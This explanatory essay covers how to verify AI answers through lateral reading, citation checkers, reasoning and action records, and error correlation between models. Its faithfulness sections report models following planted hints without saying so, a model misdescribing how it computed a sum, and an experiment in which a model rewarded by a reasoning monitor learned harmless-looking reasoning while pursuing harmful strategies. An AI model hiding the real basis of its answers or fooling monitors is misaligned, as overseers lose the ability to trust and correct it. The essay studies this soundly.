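Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew described the technique in *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), after watching 10 historians, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge websites. Although historians evaluate sources professionally, they and the students tended to stay on a site, where official-looking logos and domain names often misled them. The fact-checkers glanced at the site, then opened new browser tabs and searched for the organization behind it. They reached better-supported conclusions than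 the other two groups in much less time.

People can learn to do this fairly quickly. In a 2022 study of high school government classes in one school district, Wineburg and colleagues compared 271 students who took six 50-minute lessons in lateral reading with 228 who took the ordinary course. The first group improved significantly more at judging the credibility of online material. The researchers matched the two groups but did not assign students at random, and a test in school cannot show whether students keep up the habit at home.

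Lateral reading helps against pages written to attract AI systems. The AI Downside reports that Trellner Research found 215,128 machine-made "best software" pages on three linked domains, which together had become the third-largest source of evidence behind Perplexity's product recommendations. A buyer would learn little from reading one of these pages closely, but searching for its owner might reveal the network and show that several apparently separate recommendations came from the same place.

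Scholarly citations can share an origin too. Xu and colleagues found 16 papers that cite a machine-learning paper by the same wrong title, and they suspect the error came from the "cite" button on a website many researchers use.

### How often people open the sources

People rarely open the sources an answer cites. Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 undergraduates to use nine chat systems, study the answers and judge whether they were accurate, but gave them no instructions about references. The students used references most with ChatGPT, but even there they hovered over them only about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12%. They were still satisfied with the answers, rating most systems above 4 out of 5.

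Twelve students are a very small sample, and someone can read a source's name without moving the mouse. But these students had been asked to judge accuracy, so people without that task may click even less.

Researchers also skip these checks. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 23 of the 30 peer reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly. Of 75 researchers who used AI tools, 13 said they had cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. Likely reasons include lack of time and answers that seem plausible.

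### Automated citation checkers

A program can look up every reference in a document. Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, compared their own checker, CiteTracer, with three chatbots and two existing tools. They took real references and changed one detail in some of them, such as the title, an author or the year. The table shows how often each checker accepted an altered reference as real and how often it flagged a genuine one as false.

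| Checker | Accepted an altered reference | Rejected a genuine reference |
|---|---|---|
| CiteTracer | 0.2% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.1% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.2% | 2.3% |
| GPTZero | 32.5% | 37.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.8% | 2.5% |
| Hallucinator | 75.5% | 3.0% |

The comparison favors CiteTracer because its developers built the test around the same categories of error that it looks for. Hallucinator relies on titles and authors, so it would not be expected to detect a wrong year. GPTZero had to read references from PDF files, which is harder than using the structured data behind the other figures. Completely invented references are often easier to catch because they tend to have several wrong details. CiteTracer flagged 929 of the 957 fabricated references that conference organizers had already identified in rejected papers, and marked the other 28 as uncertain.

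The probability that a flagged reference is false depends on where the reference came from. CiteTracer flagged 99.8% of altered references and 3.3% of genuine ones, a likelihood ratio of about 30. If a chatbot invents half of its references, a warning raises the probability that a reference is false from 50% to about 97%. In the published papers that Xu and colleagues examined, about one citation in 3,000 was invalid. With the same likelihood ratio, a flagged citation in those papers would have only about a 1% chance of being invalid.

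Their own program raised far fewer false alarms, but only 739 of the 2,530 citations it flagged were invalid. Sixteen assistants spent about a month identifying the invalid ones. A journal that rejected papers based only on such warnings would treat many careful authors unfairly.

Checkers perform much worse when they judge a reference by its appearance. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) trained a simple program to spot invented references from their text alone. It achieved an AUROC of 0.834 on references from models not included in its training. That is good enough to choose which references to look up first, but not to reject any.

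Chatbots can do far worse at judging references. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models 50 valid and 50 invalid references to judge. On average, the models correctly identified 15 of the valid ones and 23 of the invalid ones, for an accuracy of 38%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the models approved 27 invalid references for every 15 valid ones, so a reference they approved was more likely to be invalid than valid. GPT-5.5 did much better in Li and colleagues' test, but it is a newer model and the references were different.

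A checker is most likely to repeat the writer's mistake when both rely on the same thing. If a model invents a reference because it resembles real ones, a similar model that does not look up the reference may accept it for the same reason. Looking it up helps only if the database is right. Xu and colleagues found a Google Scholar citation record for a paper, apparently created because other authors had cited it, but could not find the paper itself or any trace of it in the journal's archives. A checker that accepted such a record as proof would make the same mistake as those authors.

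None of the checkers in Li and colleagues' comparison tests whether a source supports the claim. An AI judge like Onweller and colleagues' can try, but it may share the biases of the model that wrote the answer. Given the flood notice, it would probably find the extended date in the first paragraph and approve the citation. It could detect the problem only by checking the fourth paragraph against the location of the employer's office.

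## Reading the reasoning and the records

An employer who has read the fourth paragraph of the flood notice may wonder how the assistant missed it. "The process" behind an answer can mean any of three things. The first is the explanation the assistant writes for the user. The second is the reasoning text, often called a chain of thought, that many models generate before they answer. The third is a record of actions, such as searches and page visits, that separate software keeps while the assistant works.

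| | What it can establish | Who could have altered it |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation for the user | That there is an argument for the answer, which the user can then check | The model, which wrote both the answer and the explanation |
| Reasoning text | What the model wrote on the way to the answer, sometimes including an influence that the answer leaves out | The developer, whose training shapes the text, and the company, which may show only a summary |
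| Action record | Whether the assistant opened the notice, and when | Whoever runs the recording software, and the assistant if it can write to the file |

An action record is especially useful for exposing false assurances. An assistant might add "I checked the official notice" to every answer, but a complete record shows whether it opened the notice for this one. The record can't show how the assistant used the page, though. It might show that the assistant fetched the flood notice at 10:02, before answering, but not whether the fourth paragraph affected the answer.

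### What makes an explanation faithful

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility (whether people find an explanation coherent) and utility (whether it helps them achieve their goals). Readers can judge plausibility from the text alone, but they need other evidence to judge faithfulness.

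Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, define a faithful explanation as one that identifies every factor that mattered to the answer and correctly describes how those factors worked together. It does not have to cover every internal calculation. Changing a stated step should be able to change the answer, and the answer should depend only on the stated steps. They also list soundness, meaning that the steps follow good standards of reasoning, but grant that a model may have reasoned badly, in which case a faithful account would include the mistake.

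Researchers traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary calculation with something like a memorized table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding the digits and carrying the one, and didn't mention the table.

### Testing faithfulness with a planted hint

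Few people can trace a model's internal activity, so many tests work from outside. The researcher plants a hint that favors a wrong answer and sees whether a model that follows the hint also mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran such a test on 12 openly available reasoning models:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
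3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the reasoning text in those cases acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the number of switches with an acknowledgment divided by the total number of switches.

Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of the test in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team arranged the options in a prompt so that the correct answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often went on to pick that letter even when it was wrong, which lowered their accuracy by as much as 36%. The pattern never appeared in their reasoning, which contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

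Those models are long out of date, and models trained to reason at length do better. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned planted cues more often than other models, although the rate varied widely from cue to cue. Barez and colleagues give that study's overall rates as 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model. They also report a 2025 test by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

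In Young's test, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and an AI judge found that the reasoning text acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a poor predictor of the rate.

The rate also varied with the type of hint. It was 79.4% for hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, 53.9% for hints attributed to the professor, and 35.5% for hints that the model had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation. An employer who mentions that their accountant expects the later date is giving a hint much like the professor's, and the assistant might adopt that date because of the hint without any sign of this in its reasoning.

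These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgment. The AI judge looked for reasoning that relied on the hint. Young's other method began by accepting any reference to the hint, and it gave a rate of 97.3% for the professor hint, compared with the judge's 53.9%. The reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but often didn't indicate that the answer depended on the professor's view. Some switches may also have happened by chance, since a model whose answers vary can give the hinted one even if the hint had no effect.

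Users who see only the final answer learn much less. A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but about 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sorts 10,506 similar cases and finds that the hint appears only in the reasoning in 55.4% of them and only in the answer in 0.5%. Final answers normally leave out much of the working, so these omissions need not be attempts at concealment, but they make the explanation written for the user a poor place to look for hidden influences.

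### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. A model's computation runs along many paths at once, and any readable account has to leave most of it out. Zaman and Srivastava replaced each reasoning text that had failed the hint test with three dots and had the model answer again. The answer changed more than 20% of the time in many of their settings, and 60% of the time in one. When the answer changed, the reasoning had helped produce the original answer even though it did not mention the hint.

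They also asked each question 128 times and estimated the probability that at least one of several hinted responses would mention the hint. For one small model given the professor hint, this probability reached nearly 90% with 16 responses. They take this as a sign that the model often leaves the hint out for lack of room. But a user normally reads only one response, and if each response had just a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the probability of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.87^16, or about 89%. For hints hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, extra responses made little difference.

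Barez and colleagues note the warning that hint tests may overstate unfaithfulness, but still regard the remaining unfaithfulness as dangerous. They add that frequently acknowledging hints does not guarantee that the rest of a model's reasoning is faithful. Unfaithful reasoning also appears without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who found that a model may answer "yes" both to whether X is greater than Y and to whether Y is greater than X.

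Reasoning text is more informative when the model needs it to solve the problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research showing that such reasoning tends to be faithful, and other research showing that models can keep generating reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. The written steps of a long calculation are therefore probably a better guide to how the model got its result than a paragraph defending a date it could have given immediately.

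This advantage may shrink as models get better at solving problems without written working. In the OpenAI paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied this ability and models' ability to control what their reasoning text contains. They expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before their release, also reports a decline. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), its researchers find that many of the properties that help people catch undesirable behavior by AI agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

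Trying to control a model's reasoning can make that reasoning even less informative. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which the model's reward depended partly on a monitor's verdict on its reasoning. The model learned to produce harmless-looking reasoning while still carrying out harmful strategies.

### Valid arguments and true histories

Claude 3.5 Haiku said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the one. This was an inaccurate account of how it got 95, but it is a good argument that 95 is right. Six and nine make 15, which leaves 5 in the ones place and carries 1 to the tens, where 3 + 5 + 1 makes 9. Someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right can check each step, as in a formal proof, without knowing how the model found it.

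Faithful reasoning can also lead to a wrong answer. Suppose the assistant considered only the first paragraph of the flood notice, and its reasoning text reads, "The notice moves the deadline to the end of February, so the employer can file then." That may be exactly how it arrived at the date, but the employer would still owe the 5,000 penalty because the extension does not cover their district.

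Faithfulness matters more when the reader can't check the argument or wants to predict what the system will do next. Barez and colleagues imagine a medical system that makes a correct diagnosis by copying the answer from similar cases in its training data, but explains it using textbook knowledge. The explanation can help a doctor confirm this patient's diagnosis. But a hospital deciding whether to buy the system would be wrong to conclude from the explanation that the system applies textbook medicine to every patient.

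Many researchers assume that reasoning text is faithful. Barez and colleagues surveyed 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning and found that 217 used methods or safety arguments that would fail if the reasoning text were unfaithful. The share was higher among the papers on medical AI, at 14 of 35.

### Explanations and evidence in experiments

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people decide whether to accept advice only to the extent that they make the advice easier to check. Its main example is a maze. If a program reports only that there is a way out, a person has to solve the maze or trust the program, but if the program draws the path, the person can quickly trace it. The drawing would be much less useful if the maze had three exits and the person wanted the nearest one, because they would still have to find the paths to the other two.

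A faithful explanation may not help a reader catch a mistake. Fok and Weld give the example of a program that wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the phrases that most influenced the result, including praise for the special effects. The highlighting could be completely accurate, but the reader would still have to read the whole review to discover that the reviewer thought the film was terrible.

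To support their thesis, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the AI's explanation allowed people to check its answer. In the five cases where it did, people working with the AI did better than either did alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three, people with the AI outperformed both, but they also did so when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence. This fits the thesis well, although Fok and Weld could already see the studies' results, which might have influenced their judgment of which explanations allowed checking.

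Advice that people can check may be useful even when it is usually wrong. Let a be the AI's accuracy and h the person's accuracy when working alone. If the person accepts every correct answer from the AI and otherwise solves the problem unaided, then

combined accuracy = a + (1 − a)h

In Fok and Weld's example, an AI that is right only 10% of the time raises one person's accuracy from 80% to 82% and another's from 50% to 55%. An AI that was right 90% of the time would raise the second person's accuracy to 95%. The calculation assumes that people always recognize a correct answer and that they find the questions the AI gets wrong no harder than the rest, and neither assumption is likely to be entirely true.

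In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied how people use explanations when they can also see the underlying evidence. They showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, including one that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, an AI system gave a verdict of true or false and a certainty score. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants could open the two documents behind each verdict before deciding whether to use it or do more research. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a third no explanation.

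| Group | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict explained | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Uncertainty explained | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |

The study found no sign that explanations helped people reject wrong advice, because the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. Participants reported using the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. Explanations did make them less likely to open every document, which 83% did in the group without explanations, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two.

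Because every group had access to the evidence, the experiment can't show how much the evidence improved their decisions. Even with the evidence available, participants used more than a third of the wrong verdicts. The conditions were also unusually favorable for checking, since the documents were one click away and Warren and colleagues told participants to treat them as reasonably reliable. The researchers left out the names of the sources, and some participants took the presence of statistics as a sign that a document was credible.

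### Audit trails and conditions for being wrong

Marchal and colleagues propose an audit trail that does more than list sources. On request, the system would explain how it chose its evidence, how much weight it gave to conflicting evidence, and under what conditions its conclusion would no longer hold. They compare this to the methods section of a scientific paper, which lets readers judge whether the conclusions are sound. They also want the explanation to be faithful, and doubt that current reasoning text meets that standard.

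In the filing case, the assistant might add, "This date is wrong if your office is outside the listed districts or if a later notice has replaced this one." The employer could check both conditions directly in a few minutes, so they would be useful even if the assistant had not used them to reach its answer.

An assistant that overlooked the fourth paragraph might not list the districts, but it could still warn that tax extensions often apply only to certain areas, which would be enough to prompt the employer to reread the notice. A list that omitted geography would be worse than no list if it persuaded the employer that there was nothing else to check.

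An audit trail that the assistant writes itself is still only an explanation. Marchal and colleagues therefore also propose technical records that other people and programs can verify. Each AI agent would have a credential listing details such as its developer and model version. When one agent requested information from another, a log that nobody could alter would store the exact query, its purpose and the requesting agent's credential. The reply would include the information, a summary of its sources and a digital signature. If two agents gave conflicting answers, a third could examine their logs and decide between them, leaving a log of its own.

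A digital signature is a code computed from content and a secret key. Changing even one character of the content makes the signature invalid, so a valid signature is strong evidence that the content came from someone with the key and that nobody has altered it since. But the content may have been false when it was signed. In the proposed log, the query would record something an agent did, while the summary of sources would still be that agent's own account.

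Marchal and colleagues propose this as a design for future systems and report no test of how well it works. They acknowledge that it would be hard to run at large scale and that records tracing content to its creators could be used for surveillance.

### What to ask for

Users don't have to wait for such a system. They can already ask for several things that make an answer easier to check:

1. The supporting passage. Read it in the original document, along with the paragraphs around it.

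2. The argument in short steps, including what it assumes about the user. If one step is "your office is in a flooded district", the employer can see at once that the argument fails.

3. The conditions that would make the answer wrong. Check the ones that apply, and try to think of others, since the assistant may have left out the one that matters.

4. The record of searches and pages opened. Look at the list in the software itself, because the assistant's description of what it did is only another assurance. If the list is complete and the notice isn't on it, the assistant did not open the notice for this answer.

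5. The reasoning text, if the company shows it. Look for signs of trouble, such as a guess at the date or heavy reliance on something the employer said. These are good reasons to check further, but their absence is only weak evidence that the answer is sound.

6. An answer to the same question with one fact changed. The employer can start two new conversations, giving the office's real location in one and a flooded district in the other. If the assistant gives the end of February both times, it is probably ignoring the location, even if its explanation mentions it.

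## When a second opinion adds evidence

Suppose the employer asks a second chatbot, from a different company, the same question, and it also gives the end of February. If it used only the first paragraph of the same notice, it would have given that date whether or not the extension covered the employer's district, so its agreement is no evidence that the employer can wait.

### Goldman's derivation

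Goldman uses Bayes' rule to work out when a second source adds anything. Let H be the claim, X the first source's assertion of it and Y the second source's. The likelihood ratio for the two assertions together is

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not-H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not-H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not-H)]

The first bracket is what the first source contributes alone. The second bracket is what the second source adds. It compares how often the second source agrees with the first when the claim is true and when it is false.

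In Goldman's main example, a guru has followers who believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is certain to agree whether the belief is true or false, so the second bracket is 1 / 1, and the agreement of a thousand followers doesn't change the odds after hearing the guru. The same goes for people who pass on a rumor uncritically.

A follower can add no evidence even if it doesn't copy everything. Suppose a payroll blog repeats 80% of the tax news on a larger site without checking any of it. It repeats true and false items equally often, so the bracket is 0.8 / 0.8, which is still 1. Goldman calls such a source a "non-discriminating reflector". If the blog checked each item and repeated 80% of the true ones but only 40% of the false ones, its agreement would double the odds that an item is true.

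Goldman describes two ways for a second source to do better than a reflector. It can bypass the first source, as a second eyewitness does, or an accountant who phones the tax authority. It can also start from the first source's reasons and look for objections that the first source never considered, as an accountant does by reading the notice through to the fourth paragraph.

Two sources are conditionally independent if, once you know the truth, learning one's answer doesn't help you predict the other's. The definition holds the truth fixed because good sources often agree simply by being right. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* gives an example in which two students each answer five-sixths of their logic problems correctly. If they work separately on yes-or-no problems, they will give the same answer to about 72% of them, so that much agreement is no sign of copying. The signs of copying are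 agreement beyond that level, especially on wrong answers.

### Coady's objection

The philosopher David Coady replied to Goldman in 2006 that followers can add evidence even if they never look into the question themselves. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain the objection with a weather forecast. People who repeat a meteorologist's forecast may be bad at predicting the weather but good at judging meteorologists, perhaps because they know how often this one has been right. If so, their agreement supports the forecast.

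A calculation supports Coady's view. Suppose the employer thinks there is a 50% chance that the deadline has moved, then reads on a payroll site that it has. The site is equally likely, as far as the employer knows, to be careful and right 95% of the time or careless and right 60% of the time. Reading the site raises the probability that the deadline has moved to about 78%. A colleague then repeats the news without having checked it, but the colleague's experience leads them to follow 80% of careful sites and only 30% of careless ones. Hearing it from the colleague raises the probability to about 85%.

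Goldman's formula gives the same result. The colleague would repeat the date about 61% of the time if it were true and 36% of the time if it were false, because a false date more often comes from a careless site. The second bracket, which is the ratio of these two rates, is about 1.7. So Coady's case fits the derivation, and it shows that a person's agreement can be evidence even when they copied the answer.

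More followers of this kind soon add little support, though. A second colleague who had judged the site separately would raise the probability to about 91%, but no number of such colleagues could raise it above 95%, the accuracy of a careful site. If the employer already knew the site was careful, even the first colleague would add no support.

Barnett's practical test is whether someone could have predicted the agreement in advance. Suppose one student copies another's exam answer after deciding that the other student is reliable. An onlooker learns something from the copied answer unless they already knew how that decision would turn out, in which case the copying was certain.

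The test also applies to sources that have never been in contact. Barnett imagines millions of people who determine a chick's sex by the same method, which is right 90% of the time and which nobody ever misapplies. Even if they all discovered the method separately, their unanimous verdict deserves 90% confidence, the same as one person's, because anyone could have predicted that they would agree.

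### Curveball

Intelligence agencies made a serious mistake of this kind before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated about 100 reports on truck-mounted laboratories for making biological weapons, all of which came from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball who was seeking asylum in Germany. German intelligence officers questioned him and passed on what he said, but would not let US officers interview him.

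In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell described the laboratories to the UN Security Council and cited four sources. A US presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the case for the laboratories had rested almost entirely on one of the four, Curveball. The Defense Intelligence Agency had identified another as a fabricator in May 2002, but analysts kept using his report. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had made up his story.

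The man's later reports added very little to his first, because a man will usually repeat his story at the next interview whether it is true or invented. Someone who counted the reports would have mistaken them for overwhelming support.

Analysts had one check that did not depend on him. Satellite images of a site he had described showed a wall where he said the trucks drove in and out. Some analysts supposed that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. That was possible, but it made the only evidence that could have exposed him seem consistent with his story.

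### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for asking many sources is a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters choose between two answers. Each voter has the same probability of being right, which is above one-half, and their votes are independent given the correct answer. Then the majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows.

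If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority vote among three is right 78% of the time, among nine 90%, and among 25 about 98%. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate, and a majority vote among nine is right about 27% of the time.

Nine independent voters will nearly always include some who are wrong, but five or more will seldom be wrong on the same question, because their errors don't tend to coincide. If all nine copy one voter who is right 70% of the time, the majority is also right 70% of the time. If the voters are partly dependent, the majority's accuracy falls in between, and adding voters may stop helping long before the majority is nearly certain to be right.

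Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan prove in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* that treating dependent votes as independent can reverse the verdict of a panel of AI judges. Suppose three chatbots, each right 80% of the time, say that a deadline has moved, and two accountants, each right 75% of the time, say that it hasn't. If the starting odds are even and all five sources are independent, the odds that the deadline has moved are 4 × 4 × 4 to 3 × 3, or 64 to 9. But if the three chatbots always give the same answer, they count as only one source. The odds are then 4 to 9, and the accountants are probably right.

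### The joint error of two advisers

Most pairs of advisers are neither independent nor identical. Error correlation, r, measures where they fall between the two. It is 0 if one adviser's errors are unrelated to the other's, and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same questions. If the advisers' error rates are p1 and p2, then

chance that both are wrong = p1·p2 + r·√(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. The formula follows from the definition of correlation. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use it in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* to separate these two causes of shared mistakes.

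If each adviser is wrong 10% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the formula becomes 0.01 + 0.09r. Two wrong answers to such a question are always the same, so the advisers agree whenever both are right or both are wrong.

| Error correlation | Both wrong | Chance of error after they agree | First adviser's errors that disagreement exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 90% |
| 0.39 | 4.5% | 5.1% | 55% |
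| 0.77 | 7.9% | 8.3% | 21% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0% |

For the second row, both advisers are wrong 4.51% of the time and both are right 84.51% of the time. They therefore agree 89.02% of the time, and when they agree, they are wrong about 5.1% of the time (4.51 / 89.02). With a 5,000 penalty at stake, the employer's expected loss from following one adviser is 500. If an independent second adviser agrees, the expected loss falls to about 60. If the advisers' errors have a correlation of 0.39, it falls only to about 250.

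When a question has many possible answers, two mistaken advisers may give different wrong ones, so their agreement is stronger evidence than the table suggests. A made-up date, for example, could be any day of the year. But the employer is choosing between two plausible dates, January 31 and the end of February, which is close to a yes-or-no question.

### Nine models and about two votes

The figure of 0.39 comes from Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which tested nine models from seven companies: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and said whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the answer given by most of the 100 people who labeled that pair.

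The errors of two models had an average correlation of 0.391. To express what this does to a panel, Kohli uses a formula from survey statistics for the effective number of votes among k voters:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If k estimates each have variance v and every pair has correlation r, their average has variance v(1 + (k − 1)r) / k. An average of n independent estimates has variance v / n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the formula. For the nine models, it gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, five models would provide about 2.0 votes, a hundred would provide about 2.5, and no number of models could provide more than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

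The panel's majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model, Qwen3-32B. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual weaknesses would have reached about 94%. The models averaged about 67.5%, so a user who didn't know which was best would still have gained a few points by taking the majority answer.

All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 90.9% of them. When at least one dissented, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. Unanimity was about four times as common when the majority answer was right as when it was wrong. That is useful evidence, but far weaker than nine matching answers would appear to be. Kohli calculates that if the judges were independent, a unanimous answer would be wrong only about once in 5,000 times.

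When a sentence pair is ambiguous, a model that disagrees with most people has not clearly made a mistake. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models provided only 2.7 effective votes. They provided 2.0 on a different task, choosing the better of two chatbot replies.

Kohli also estimates that panels of people provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on three sets of sentence pairs, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. The human estimate draws ten labels for each pair and treats the people as interchangeable. The comparison favors people because the correct answer is defined as whatever most of the 100 people chose, so they can't all be wrong together as the models can. The estimates are therefore better evidence that people disagreed more among themselves than the models did, and weaker evidence that people's mistakes about the world are more independent.

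### Other tests of shared mistakes

Models outside Kohli's panel also share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard, which had 71 models, and 42% of the time on the other, which had 349. Random choice would have given 33% and 13%.

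Two chatbots can be expected to pick the same wrong answer more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as machines. But the reason for the match makes little difference to someone deciding what to believe. If both chatbots are prone to the same error, the second one's agreement is poor evidence that the first is right.

Models from the same company, or built on the same base design, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and design. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

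They also used some models to grade others, with the grader's own answers as the key. Each grader gave inflated scores to less accurate models, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. When a user asks one chatbot to check another's answer, the checker may likewise approve a mistake it would have made itself.

Ding found a similar pattern in a small sample of 46 graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both missed 15 of them and gave the same wrong answer to 10 of those, about twice as many as unrelated errors would produce. Each model usually repeated these answers when asked again, so checking either model's consistency would not have revealed the errors. The excess was also clear for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but could have been chance for Claude Opus 4.7.

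In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all with known outcomes. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, about twice as high as in Kohli's panel, which makes the three models worth about 1.2 independent votes. Removing questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference.

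That figure partly reflects how Spiro defines an error, as the forecast probability minus the outcome, where yes is 1 and no is 0. Two forecasters who gave every coin toss a 50% chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure, though neither had made a mistake. Some of the 0.77 must come from events nobody could have foreseen. Spiro compares the figure with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, not from these questions.

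*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to the filing case. It gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models without internet access. The models included Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2, and weaker ones such as Amazon's Nova Lite and Cohere's Command R. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone.

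The majority lost to the best model partly because weak models had an equal vote. The 15 models averaged about 75%, so voting beat a typical model, as it did with Kohli's panel. Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the group "knows" the answer even when the vote is wrong. That inference is weak because each question had four options, so 15 random guesses would include at least one correct answer 98.7% of the time.

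### Why models make the same mistakes

Spiro suggests three causes but does not test them. Companies train their models on much of the same public text, use human ratings to push them toward similar habits, and build them on similar designs. A false statement that many websites repeat can then reach several models.

Models can also lack the same information. Manrique and colleagues found that almost every model missed some questions that depended on a resolution the models had not received, and one about a 2024 court ruling that the researchers considered too recent for the training text. Nearly all the models also missed questions whose correct option was "both" or "none of the above", because they tended to pick a specific option that sounded plausible.

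A faulty answer key can make models appear to share errors, since two models that are both right will both be marked wrong. This is unlikely to explain most of the shared error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers 15 small models that made rough estimates of quantities. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme values. An audit flagged 5.5% of the key's answers as possibly wrong, but leaving those questions out changed the results little. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than models from different families.

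In these studies, better models shared a larger proportion of their errors, but they can still be wrong together less often because they make fewer errors. For example, two advisers that are each wrong 10% of the time, with a correlation of 0.39, are both wrong on 4.5% of yes-or-no questions. If better versions are each wrong only 3% of the time, they are both wrong on 1.8% of questions, even with a correlation of 0.6. None of the studies tested the leading models of late 2026, whose error rates and correlations could both be different.

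### A different company or a better adviser

A natural response to shared error is to get the second opinion from another company's model. Gorbett and colleagues used 15 models with public weights, from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J families, to test how much this helps. The models judged whether each of a fixed set of claims was true. For this comparison, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read a verdict from each model's internal activity instead of using its written answers.

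Pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from different families.

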